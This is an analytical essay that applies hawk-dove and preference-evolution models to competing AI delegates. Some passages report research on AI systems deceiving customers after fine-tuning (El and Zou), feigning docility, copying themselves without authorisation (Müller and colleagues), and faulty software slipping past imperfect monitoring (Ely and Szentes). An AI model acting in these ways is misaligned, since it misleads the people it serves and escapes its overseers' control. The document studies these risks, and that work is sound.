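Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, come close to modelling agents that can be restored after a fight with no lasting harm. They simulated animals in groups of eight that learned whom to fight and whom to give way to. When fighting reduced an animal's strength and raised its risk of death, nearly all pairs settled which of them was dominant in their first contest. When Leimar and Bshary removed both effects, the animals kept fighting, no hierarchy formed and stronger animals no longer had more offspring.

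Backups may also lower V, because a restored loser can compete for the prize again. Grafen notes that winning a territory is worth less where territories change hands often. If backups halved both V and C, the share of hawks would stay the same. That share would rise only if backups reduced the cost of losing by a larger proportion than they reduced the value of winning.

### When yielding costs everything

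C is also zero when a delegate has no backup and its owner will delete it for yielding, because it then ceases to exist whether it yields or fights and loses.

Maynard Smith and Price considered such a case in 1973. They suggested changing the payoff for retreating unhurt from 0 to −100, the same as for serious injury, and stated that this would make Hawk the best strategy. Two Retaliators normally display until one retreats, and their published average is 29.0. The change would lower it by 50 to −21.0. A Hawk among Retaliators would do better, since neither side in that contest ever retreats unhurt and its average stays at −18.1. A Mouse among Hawks would do far worse, at about −80. Maynard Smith and Price also considered raising the penalty for injury to −500 while keeping the payoff for retreat at 0, as for a long-lived animal with many chances to mate. That would favour more cautious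 strategies.

Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar extended the argument to fatal fights in 1990. Under their condition, as reported by Cronin and Monnin (2010) in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, fatal fighting can evolve when the future is worth less than 1 − r times the current prize, where r is the contestants' relatedness. The assortment formula for pure hawks and doves gives the same threshold. If losing a fight destroys an agent's whole future, the cost C is the value of that future, and doves disappear when C/V falls to 1 − r, where V is the value of the prize. With V = 2 and C = 1, doves survive only if r is above one half. Meeting copies therefore protects doves less when agents have little to lose.

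Close relatives may nevertheless give way even when yielding means death. Cronin and Monnin studied queens of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis*, whose colonies keep only one. In experiments with two queens, the second-born usually died without fighting, even when the first-born had lost a mandible and couldn't bite properly. Cronin and Monnin argue that a fight might kill both queens, while a queen that gives way and dies can still pass on shared genes through her surviving sister. If the two are equally strong, the second-born should give way when the risk of both dying exceeds (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is their relatedness. This threshold is one in seven for full sisters (r = 0.75) and zero for exact copies, which suggests that two copies contesting the same account should settle for any outcome that leaves one of them intact.

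A convention for avoiding fights can fail among unrelated agents if some of them always lose under it. If the convention is that holders keep what they have, delegates avoid fighting as long as each is sometimes the holder. Grafen argued that this breaks down when ownership lasts a long time, reproduction depends on it and vacancies are rare. Newcomers that respect the convention then never get anything, so they may as well fight, which Grafen called the "desperado effect". A convention that favours older animals avoids this problem, because young animals that give way will benefit from it when they are older.

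Yielding is more attractive to an agent that has something to fall back on. In Leimar and Bshary's simulations, when only the top-ranked animal received the contested share of reproduction, the lowest-ranked fought much less if most reproduction was uncontested. An owner could apply the same idea by keeping agents that yield and refusing to restore agents destroyed in fights they started. If the owner restored both kinds, they would have the same future, and agents would lose this reason to yield.

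### Whose loss counts

When a rival crashes a delegate and the owner restores it from yesterday's backup, the instance (the one running copy) loses a day's work, while the lineage loses nothing. The principal, the person or firm the delegate acts for, may have lost an important contract. These losses can differ greatly, and C depends on which of them affects the number of future copies.

Fitness measures how common a disposition becomes, so selection depends on the lineage's loss, C. The principal's loss affects selection only through what the principal does next. If a firm loses a million dollars and restores the same delegate, C may still be close to zero. If it switches to a milder product, C is high even though the old delegate is still saved on disk. Backups therefore encourage aggression only when principals restore the same disposition.

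The best choice for an instance can destroy its lineage. Brennan and colleagues model copies that must each choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only the copies that chose the task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only those that obeyed the rule. Choosing the task gives an instance its best chance of reproducing, 80%. But if every copy chooses the task, the lineage dies out in the first generation when only copies that obeyed the rule can reproduce. The lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% obey the rule, although a copy's average chance of reproducing is then only 68%.

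Suppose that attacking is advantageous in most months, but platforms occasionally ban every delegate that attacked. With a 20% chance of a ban each month, a lineage that always attacks has about a 7% chance of lasting a year. An instance with a backup may risk almost nothing in a single contest, even though its lineage faces a large risk. This favours lineages whose copies don't all behave alike, rather than lineages that are always peaceful. This reasoning also assumes that a ban eliminates every attacker. If the developer kept a copy and released it after the ban, the lineage would recover.

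### Updates that reach a whole fleet

A new disposition in an animal population usually starts with one or a few individuals, and the definition of evolutionary stability relies on this. Alger and Weibull define a strategy as stable if, for each alternative, there is some share of the population below which the alternative does worse. This does not guarantee that the strategy will resist an alternative above that share, which can be small, or two alternatives that arrive together. Leimar and McNamara also require that selection bring the population back after a disturbance, but only after a small one.

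A vendor's update can be far larger. In a population of only hawks and doves, it has no lasting effect as long as both types survive, because selection returns the share of hawks to V/C. If the update makes every delegate a dove, they remain doves until someone introduces a hawk. Large updates matter more when the population has a tipping point, as it does with first strikes or with retaliators.

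Suppose one vendor supplies 70% of the delegates in a population of retaliators. After a lawsuit, the vendor issues an update that forbids its delegates to hit back, which turns them into doves. The update is meant to reduce violence, but it raises the share of doves past the 67% limit, so the next few hawks spread until they make up half the population. Without the update, it would have taken hundreds of failed invasions by hawks to raise the share of doves that far.

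The same mechanism can restore peace. A few retaliators can't spread in a population of half hawks and half doves, but under the replicator equation, they drive out the hawks if an update creates enough of them at once. The update has to convert about 35% of the population if it converts only doves, 40% if it converts hawks and doves alike, and 41% if it converts only hawks. Converting doves is slightly more effective than converting hawks because it also removes the hawks' easiest targets.

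Developers also choose the direction of an update, unlike mutation, which is blind, so they can breed agents for mildness as farmers breed livestock. How much selection matters between updates depends on its speed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the intensity of selection crucial for predicting outcomes, and this intensity includes how quickly users adopt or drop agents and how quickly developers replace them. If vendors release new versions every month and customers take a year to switch, the mix of dispositions will mostly reflect the vendors' latest decisions. Speed also matters for correcting mistakes. The vendor that banned retaliation can simply reverse its update if no hawks have appeared yet. Once hawks make up half the population, the reversal works only if it turns more than a third of all delegates back into retaliators.

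## Does it pay to be known as aggressive or as restrained?

In the basic hawk-dove game, contestants learn what kind of opponent they face only when the contest begins. If opponents know a delegate's disposition beforehand, that disposition also affects how they behave. With V = 2 and C = 4, a self-interested delegate that knows it is facing a hawk will yield, and the hawk takes the whole prize without a fight. Schelling described this advantage of commitment in 1960, and economists have since worked out when selection would favour it.

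### Selection on preferences

The indirect evolutionary approach goes back to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. Each agent inherits a preference, meaning a ranking of possible outcomes, instead of a fixed action. Agents see each other's preferences, and each chooses the action that best suits its own, given what the other will do. Material payoffs then determine which preferences become more common. A preference can spread even if it leads agents away from the most profitable action, as long as opponents' responses to it make up for the loss.

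The standard example is the externality game. Two agents each choose a level of activity, and agent i's payoff is

a_i(k a_j + m − a_i),

where m is the basic return on activity and k is the effect of one agent's activity on the other's return. When k is negative the agents compete, like two delegates sending requests to the same overloaded server. When k is positive they help each other, like two delegates adding to a shared dataset. Each agent maximises its own payoff plus α times the other's. An agent with α = 0 is self-interested, one with a positive α is altruistic, and one with a negative α is spiteful. At α = −1/3, for instance, an agent would give up 1 unit to make the other lose anything more than 3.

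An agent's best choice of activity is a_i = [m + (1 + α)k a_j]/2. With m = 1 and k = −1, a self-interested agent (α = 0) cuts its activity by half a unit for every unit its opponent adds, while a spiteful agent with α = −1/3 cuts its own by only a third of a unit. When the two meet, the spiteful agent's activity is 0.4 and the self-interested agent's is 0.3, which gives them payoffs of 0.12 and 0.09. Two self-interested agents would get 0.111 each. Spiteful agents mostly meet self-interested ones at first, so they spread because they get more from those meetings than self-interested agents get from each other.

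As spite becomes common, opponents back down less and there is less to gain from further spite. Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that the only evolutionarily stable concern for the other is k/(2 − k). That is −1/3 when k = −1, and by then everyone gets 0.094. When k = 0.5, the same formula gives altruism of 1/3:

| Payoffs with m = 1 | k = −1 (stable α = −1/3) | k = 0.5 (stable α = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
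| Everyone is self-interested | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Lone agent with the stable α among self-interested agents | 0.120 | 0.446 |
| Its opponent | 0.090 | 0.465 |
| Everyone has the stable α | 0.094 | 0.469 |
| Best that everyone could get | 0.125 | 0.500 |

The lone altruist gains much less than its partner. This doesn't matter in a large population, but with twelve or fewer competitors, the partner's gain would raise the others' average payoff above the altruist's.

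Alger (2022) points out in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that such a preference is equivalent to a rule for how far to adjust to what the other side just did. A spiteful delegate in this sense is one known to be stubborn, and none of this requires delegates to have feelings about each other.

### Where toughness pays and where it fails

Opponents back down from the spiteful agent when k is negative, and they match the altruist's extra effort when k is positive. Alger reports that this difference determines which preference is stable in a broad class of games, among agents that care about their own payoff plus some multiple of the other's. Spite is stable if actions are strategic substitutes, and altruism is stable if they are strategic complements. This holds whether the actions help or harm the other side, so visible restraint can benefit an agent even in a conflict, if attacks provoke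 attacks.

The illustrative first-strike model is a conflict of that kind. Suppose V = 2, C = 4 and first strikes succeed half the time (s = 0.5). A self-interested agent that can see which type it faces does best to attack an attacker, which then gets −1, and to share with a retaliator, which then gets 1. An agent known as restrained therefore gets 2 more than one known as aggressive. This result holds only if s is below two thirds. At s = 0.7, a self-interested agent would attack the retaliator, which would then average −3.1.

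In hawk-dove, where opponents can yield in time, visible aggression does much better. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, describe committed hawks that invade a self-interested population because everyone else gives way to them. With V = 2 and C = 4, and with everyone's disposition visible, the payoffs are:

| Payoff to | against hawk | against retaliator | against dove | against self-interested |
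|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-interested | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

When two self-interested agents meet, each attacks half the time and their average payoff is 0.5. A lone hawk among them gets 2, so hawks spread until they make up 60% of the population, where both types average 0.2. Fights then break out in 40% of contests, compared with 25% when agents can't see each other's dispositions, and the average payoff is less than half as high. Visibility helps each hawk avoid fights with self-interested agents, but hawks become so common that they mostly fight each other.

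Retaliators also gain from being visible. A lone retaliator among self-interested agents gets 1, twice what those agents get from each other. Once retaliators are common, hawks get −1 and can't invade. Self-interested agents can't take over either, because they do only as well against retaliators as retaliators do, and they do worse against each other than retaliators do against them.

Visibility also counters the slow drift towards doves that makes retaliators vulnerable. Self-interested agents take the whole prize from any dove they recognise, so a few of them spread whenever doves become more common, and the doves then decline relative to retaliators. This makes a population of visible retaliators more secure than one whose members can't tell who would hit back. Retaliators still have trouble becoming established among hawks. In the population with 60% hawks, a lone retaliator averages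 −0.2.

### Hidden preferences and fixed commitments

Unusual preferences lose their advantage if nobody can see them. Alger explains that self-interested preferences are then stable, because opponents respond only to how the population behaves on average. In the competitive version of the externality game, a secretly spiteful agent among self-interested ones still uses too much of the resource, but its opponents no longer use less in response. It gets 0.108, less than their 0.111.

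Opponents can also see a threat and ignore it. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that the usual models require every agent to respond optimally to its opponent's preferences, which lets spiteful opponents exploit it. They add agents that commit to one action regardless of their opponent. If everyone always chooses an activity of 1/3, a spiteful newcomer can't make others lower their activity, and it gets the same 0.108 as it would if its spite were secret.

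If agents can use fixed actions, no strategy in the externality game is evolutionarily stable. A population of spiteful agents is only neutrally stable, because agents that always choose 0.375 do exactly as well among them and can become more common by chance. Once these agents are common, spite no longer changes what opponents do, and a self-interested agent does better against them than they do against each other. Visible spite therefore lasts only while enough opponents adjust to it.

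### Secret handshakes

Arthur Robson pointed out in 1990 that newcomers with a "secret handshake", a signal that the incumbents don't notice or don't use, could invade a population that wastes resources. The newcomers cooperate with anyone who gives the signal and treat incumbents as incumbents treat each other. In a population of hawks with V = 4 and C = 2, for example, everyone gets 1. If a fraction ε of the population is replaced by newcomers that share with each other, the newcomers average (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 2 = 1 + ε, while the hawks still average 1.

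Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised the argument in 2007. If agents can have any preferences over outcomes and can see each other's preferences, only populations that achieve the highest joint payoff can be stable. This counts against spite lasting in the externality game and against the mixture of 60% hawks and 40% self-interested agents being stable. Newcomers to that mixture could imitate the self-interested agents but share peacefully with each other. Visible retaliators already share, so newcomers would gain nothing over them by doing the same.

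Selection favors this only weakly at first, because newcomers that make up 1% of the population gain only 0.01 per contest. Heller and Mohlin (2019) note in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* that a handshake can fail if incumbents already use every available signal or respond to new signals in a way that hurts the newcomers. An agent could also imitate the handshake and then attack.

### When deception evolves too

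In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences. Each agent has preferences and a level of sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. If it fails, or if both agents have the same level, they see each other's preferences.

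Even when deception is easy, every stable population achieves the highest joint payoff in nearly all the games that Heller and Mohlin study, because equally sophisticated agents cannot deceive each other and the handshake argument applies to them. However, easy deception can leave a game with no stable population.

If agents have some way to punish, cooperation is stable when the gain from betraying a cooperator is smaller than what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. For each level of sophistication, they divide the payoff an agent gives up for its extra sophistication by the probability that it fools the least sophisticated agents. The effective cost is the lowest of these values. The probability matters because a deceiver gives up that payoff in every contest but gains only when the deception works.

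In the first-strike model with s = 0.9, an agent gets 1.7 by attacking a restrained opponent and 1 by sharing, so it gains 0.7 from betrayal. Suppose extra sophistication reduces its score by 0.2 per contest. If it fools naive agents a quarter of the time, it loses 0.8 per successful deception, which is more than it gains, so restraint can be stable. If it fools them half the time, it loses only 0.4 per successful deception, and restraint fails. This kind of restraint can survive at a much higher s than conditional restraint, but only because agents preemptively attack any opponent they recognise as an attacker.

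### The price of complexity

DiGiovanni and colleagues subtract a small penalty from the payoff of any agent that reads its opponent and works out a response, because doing so takes effort. Agents with a fixed action face no penalty. In a single game, the ordinary self-interested action (1/3 in the competitive example) then becomes the only evolutionarily stable strategy, however small the penalty, so neither altruism nor spite survives.

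The result can reverse when agents play several different games. An agent with fixed actions needs a separate action for each game and incurs a penalty for each distinct action it uses. An agent with a single preference incurs one penalty for the preference and one for the reasoning it uses to work out what to do in any game.

DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played two externality games for 30 rounds. In each round, an agent usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population, and very occasionally to a random strategy. When one game had almost no externality, spite evolved if the other game's k was clearly below zero, and altruism evolved if it was clearly above zero. When that k was within 0.1 of zero, the agents ended up roughly self-interested or, in one case, always playing the same action.

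When one game was strongly competitive (k = −0.75) and the other weakly cooperative (k = 0.05), the population became spiteful even if only a small share of its games were competitive. Raising that share above about 10% made little further difference. A strongly cooperative game similarly pushed the population towards altruism, and an equal mix of k = −0.5 and k = 0.5 produced some altruism. With those last two games, populations whose preferences evolved this way had high payoffs when at most half of the games were competitive, but nearly the lowest when 90% were.

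DiGiovanni and colleagues raised the penalty for each separate rule until agents with a general preference almost always won, so these simulations show which preferences evolve when that penalty is large enough. It had to be 100 to 200 times the penalty for reasoning, which they admit may look unrealistic, though it was still less than 1% of a typical payoff. They suggest that AI systems trained together by reinforcement learning could similarly develop altruism or spite, because training often favours simple strategies. If so, a delegate that learned to be tough in a few fiercely competitive markets might also be tough in markets where cooperation would be profitable.

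Complexity costs can also stop the secret handshake from spreading. A newcomer bears this cost in every contest, but benefits from recognising its own kind only when it meets them. In the hawk population with V = 4 and C = 2, a cost of 0.01 per contest stops handshakers from spreading until they exceed 1% of the population. A new trait in animals would rarely start above that threshold, but a vendor with 30% of the market could exceed it with a single update.

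### A reputation for winning

Opponents may know only a delegate's record. The biologist Rufus Johnstone modelled this in 2001 by adding eavesdroppers to hawk-dove. An eavesdropper yields to an opponent that won its previous contest and attacks one that lost. Many researchers had thought that eavesdropping would reduce violence by helping animals avoid dangerous rivals, according to Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*. Johnstone found the opposite. With V = 2 and C = 4, the formulas that Baker and colleagues give for the model imply:

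| | Without eavesdropping | With eavesdropping |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 50% | 50% |
| Doves | 50% | 10% |
| Eavesdroppers | – | 40% |
| Contests that become fights | 25% | 44% |
| Average payoff | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Hawks won their previous contest 69% of the time and doves only 6%, so eavesdroppers usually yield to hawks and attack doves, which avoids some fights. But a win now also makes the next opponent more likely to yield. In Johnstone's words, this reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource". Agents therefore attack 70% of the time instead of 50%. Raising C to 20 makes fights rare, but eavesdropping still increases them from 1% of contests to nearly 4%.

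In Johnstone's model, all contestants are equally strong, so a past win doesn't predict who would win the next fight. *Social Eavesdropping* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) instead assumes that the stronger animal always wins, and it models groups of three in which the third animal watches the first fight. Weak animals then do best to avoid known winners, and fighting declines. In one version, where fighting harms each side as much as the prize would benefit it, a third of animals are strong enough to fight an unknown opponent, but only about 7% are strong enough to challenge a known winner.

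Whether public records make delegates more aggressive may therefore depend on how much the delegates differ in ability. If one runs on a far more capable model, rivals can see from its record which contests they would lose and avoid them. If they all run on similar models, a win is mostly luck, but it still intimidates the next opponent. Neither theoretical model tracks who attacked first. A retaliator that wins after being attacked gets the same record as a hawk that started a fight and won, so a list of wins and losses can't reward restraint.

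A reputation for aggression is worth less if others can refuse to deal with its owner. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, study agents that choose their partners. The pairings are stable, meaning that no two agents would both rather be with each other than with their current partners. If agents in such a population could see each other's types, retaliators could pair up and get 1 each, leaving the hawks to fight each other and get −1 each.

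Wang and Wu find that when preferences are hidden, agents can still prevail if they value only dealings with their own type and aim for the highest joint payoff in those dealings. Agents that put efficiency first and their own payoff second can lose out, because they can't be sure who will accept an offer to cooperate. Both results depend on agents being free to switch partners, but a delegate that needs a particular server or account may have to deal with whoever else wants it.

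### Proof of a disposition

Animals can prove some physical traits more easily than their intentions. Funnel-web spiders that fight over a web vibrate it, which reveals their weight, and the lighter spider retreats. The display normally works because a light spider can't shake the web like a heavy one, but a small lead weight glued to its back can turn a likely loser into a winner. A display of rage would bring the benefits of being a visible hawk only if a calm animal couldn't imitate it. Otherwise, bluffers would copy it until opponents ignored it. Heller and Mohlin quote the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who warn that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible".

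Software might be able to prove how it will behave better than an animal can. A delegate could let others read its code, or a trusted party could certify that it will never do certain things. The most direct effect would be to make deception take more resources or work less often, so deceivers would gain less from it. This is an inference from the models, since none of them includes code that agents can inspect. The code that others inspect must also be the code that runs, or an owner could show them a peaceful program and then switch to another.

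Inspection would make every kind of commitment more credible, so it would not in itself favour restraint. Against self-interested opponents in hawk-dove, a certified hawk gets 2, a certified retaliator 1 and a certified dove 0. An owner would therefore profit most from a certificate that its delegate never backs down, unless buyers avoid visibly aggressive delegates. A platform could refuse to issue that certificate and instead certify that a delegate never attacks first, which would still be worth more than the 0.5 that uncertified self-interested agents get from each other. Certifying that a delegate never fights back would be a mistake, because attackers would then know whom to target.

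Reading the instructions of a delegate built on a language model may not be enough to predict its behaviour, because the same instructions can produce different behaviour in different situations. Limits on what a delegate can do, such as having no permission to lock a rival out of an account, should be easier to check than its intentions. Readable code would also make secret handshakes easier, which experiments with programs that can read each other's code can test.

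Publishing a delegate's code to prove it won't strike first can also make it easier to attack, because the code may reveal how to disable it. If publishing the code raised s from 0.5 to 0.7, a self-interested opponent that would have shared the prize would attack instead, and the delegate's average payoff would fall from 1 to −3.1.

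## Would a market for AI delegates reward aggression?

In the hawk-dove game, a disposition becomes more common when it earns more than the alternatives. In a market, it must also appeal to buyers, who may want a delegate that fights hard or one that stays out of trouble. People who apply evolutionary theory to AI disagree about whether a competitive market would reward aggression or restraint, partly because they disagree about how much control buyers and developers will keep.

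### Why Hendrycks expects selfish agents to win

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three. Firms and armies will adapt agents to different needs. Developers will make new agents by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses an earlier design or earlier data. Agents that are more accurate, cheaper or harder to switch off will spread more widely.

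These conditions imply that selection will occur, but not what it will favour, so Hendrycks adds two premises. The first is that natural selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, for example, and a gene for caring for all cubs would not last long. The second is that selection may become the dominant force in AI development, because companies that keep their agents under close control will lose to companies that don't. Hendrycks sees signs of this already. People could inspect the rules of the chess program Deep Blue, but the deep learning systems that replaced such programs are more capable and much harder to understand.

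The most important step for delegates concerns side-constraints, which are rules about how an agent may pursue its goal. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. The two agents usually behave alike, but only the second can break the law when doing so would be profitable and go unnoticed, so it earns more on average. By the same reasoning, an agent that can attack whenever it would benefit should do better than one that never attacks first. This argument is good as long as the constraint doesn't change how others treat the agent.

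Hendrycks is mainly concerned with how AIs would treat people. Reciprocity could lead AIs to cooperate with each other because they would have something to offer one another, but people might eventually have little to offer them. Hendrycks also warns that arms races could leave AIs in perpetual conflict. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether selection would favour preemptive aggression among delegates. Selfishness in Hendrycks's sense is compatible with restraint, since a retaliator also spreads its traits when holding back earns more than attacking.

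### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could meet Lewontin's conditions. But domestic dogs meet them too, and people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness.

Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through uncontrolled competition among models. Developers can also foresee some consequences of their choices and try to remove systems that seem selfish or deceitful. Boudry later wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

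An agent might pretend to be docile because it understands what its developers are selecting for. Boudry and Friederich reply that this presupposes an agent that is already selfish. For natural selection to produce such an agent, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

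They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money over many generations. Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems have already taken the first steps towards this, citing experiments in which they copied themselves without explicit prompting or exploited security holes to make unauthorised copies. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but says that today's systems are domesticated.

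Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People who wanted fighting dogs have bred them, and an army that wanted AI systems that kill well could select for that.

### Docile to its owner

Selection by buyers could make AI delegates docile towards their owners and aggressive towards everyone else. A firm may want a delegate that obeys its instructions, never lies to it and drives rivals off a shared server, just as the buyer of a guard dog wants it to be gentle with the household and fierce with intruders.

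The delegate each buyer wants can therefore differ from the kind all buyers would prefer everyone to use. As in the hawk-dove game, all buyers would be better off if every delegate were a dove than in the market that selection produces, but any one buyer would then gain by choosing a hawk.

Boudry and Friederich point to aviation as evidence that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a serious failure can ruin one. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and led to costly settlements, which contributed to the company's bankruptcy. But passengers want safety because they are on the plane. When a delegate attacks a rival, the victim has no say in which delegate the attacker's owner buys.

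Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since an accident can harm people who never chose the reactor. Boudry and Friederich describe how reactor safety standards rose over decades, to the point where some analysts consider them excessive. They conclude that competition need not erode safety if consumer preferences, regulation or liability favor it. Consumer preferences are the least reliable of these for preventing attacks on outsiders.

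Buyers may not always want their own delegates to be aggressive. In Anthropic's Project Deal, aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to prices. A firm may also worry that a delegate willing to deceive or sabotage rivals would eventually do the same to the firm.

### Training models to win customers

If developers train a model on customers' choices, deception that persuades customers becomes more common. Boudry argues that a language model's deception is only an appearance, because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That may be true of many chatbots, but not of a model trained this way.

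El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the preferences of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories, producing two versions of each. GPT-4o mini played twenty customers, voters or readers with different personas, who chose between the two versions. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

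The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms. These are the results for the second version of the training:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with falsehoods before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
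| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The training also worked on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

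In absolute terms, sales rose by only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points. El and Zou report a 6.3% rise in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing in their abstract, but those figures come from different versions of the training. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, so some of the change may be a side effect of fine-tuning. Training a model on pitches chosen at random would help to separate this side effect from the effect of the audience's choices.

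Most of this conduct is deception rather than aggression. A seller could win customers with a false claim, but it could not damage its competitor. The closest thing to an attack was the populist rhetoric in campaign statements, such as accusing "the radical progressive left" of an assault on the Constitution. The share of statements containing such rhetoric rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. A test for aggression would have to let sellers sabotage each other, for instance by filing false complaints that take down a rival's listing.

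Hendrycks had predicted the kind of effect that El and Zou found, since an agent can spread by merely appearing useful. The results also weaken the comparison with dog breeding, because breeders can usually see whether a dog bites, but customers who choose the better pitch may not know that it is false.

### Machines that build machines

In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who feared an AI catastrophe had not set out their argument in a formal model. That October, Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, published the abstract of a paper that models selection among AI systems, in a post titled *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

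Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine firms that own machines run by AI software. Each machine uses electricity to produce output. The software has one setting, h, and turns the first h units of output into new machines that carry the same software and the rest into consumer goods. In the efficient economy h is 1, so each machine makes one replacement and leaves the rest for consumers. People can't rewrite the software, but they set the price of machines and decide how much electricity each one gets.

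Suppose a copying error raises h to 1.1 in a few machines. If nobody can tell them apart, they get the same electricity as the rest and make 1.1 copies each, so their number grows by 10% per generation. Ely and Szentes show that in this case, the only stable outcome has so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself, and consumers get nothing.

Prices can prevent this if buyers know exactly what software each machine carries. When the faulty machines are worth nothing, a firm that owns one gains nothing by letting it make extra copies, so the firm gives it less electricity and the machine makes at most one copy. But if buyers could recognise the faulty machines and still paid the same price for them, the fault would spread.

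The most surprising result is that the efficient outcome is unstable even when buyers can see almost everything. Suppose they observe how many machines each machine has made, with a random error of at most a in either direction. They destroy all the new machines whenever this reading is higher than an efficient machine could have produced. The faulty software then multiplies each generation by

h × G(1 + a − h),

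where G(x) is the probability that the error is x or less.

For example, suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones (a triangular distribution). With h = 1.05, buyers detect the fault an eighth of the time, and use of the software falls by about 8% per generation. With h = 1.01, they detect it only once in 200 times, and use grows by about 0.5% per generation. More precise readings would reduce the size of fault that can spread, but a small enough fault would still spread.

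This conclusion depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that very large errors are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect a machine with h = 1.01 in 5% of cases, and its software would become about 4% less common each generation. Imperfect monitoring can therefore be enough to select against such a machine under other assumptions about the errors.

The model still gives a reason why harmful traits might build up without developers noticing, which Boudry and Friederich had found missing. It applies most directly to AI systems that make their own copies. If people do all the copying, an undetected tendency to attack spreads by selection only if it also improves the results that buyers care about. The machines in the model don't fight each other, so it shows how a fault can escape market pressure but not whether that fault would be aggression.

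### An AI that cannot defect

A constraint can be an advantage if others respond to it. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) study users who play a Prisoner's Dilemma and choose between a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can also defect. In their numerical example, the payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

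Two users meet at random and each chooses an AI, at no cost. They see each other's choice, then act at the same time. Some users are selfish and care only about these payoffs. The others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at an extra 3, so they prefer cooperating with a cooperator (worth 6 to them) to exploiting one (worth 5). They still prefer to defect against a defector. Neither user can see the other's type.

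Without the moral AI, a conditional cooperator cooperates only if the other user is at least 50% likely to do so, so if only 40% of users are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1. A conditional cooperator who sees that the other user has the moral AI knows that user will cooperate, and cooperates too. Selfish users who see this defect. They never choose the moral AI themselves, because it would prevent them from defecting.

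In this population, 70% of conditional cooperators use the moral AI. In 12% of their meetings, the other user is a conditional cooperator with the unconstrained AI, and using the moral AI turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, which they value as a gain of 5. In the 60% of meetings where the other user is selfish, they lose 1 by using the moral AI. The expected gain and loss are both 0.6, so conditional cooperators are indifferent between the two AIs.

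Ao and Wu then apply the indirect evolutionary approach, in which users with higher material payoffs become more common. The extra 3 doesn't count as a material payoff. Their formulas give:

| Conditional cooperators | Share of them with the moral AI | Share of all users with the moral AI | Conditional cooperators' average payoff | Selfish users' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
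| 30% | 53% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
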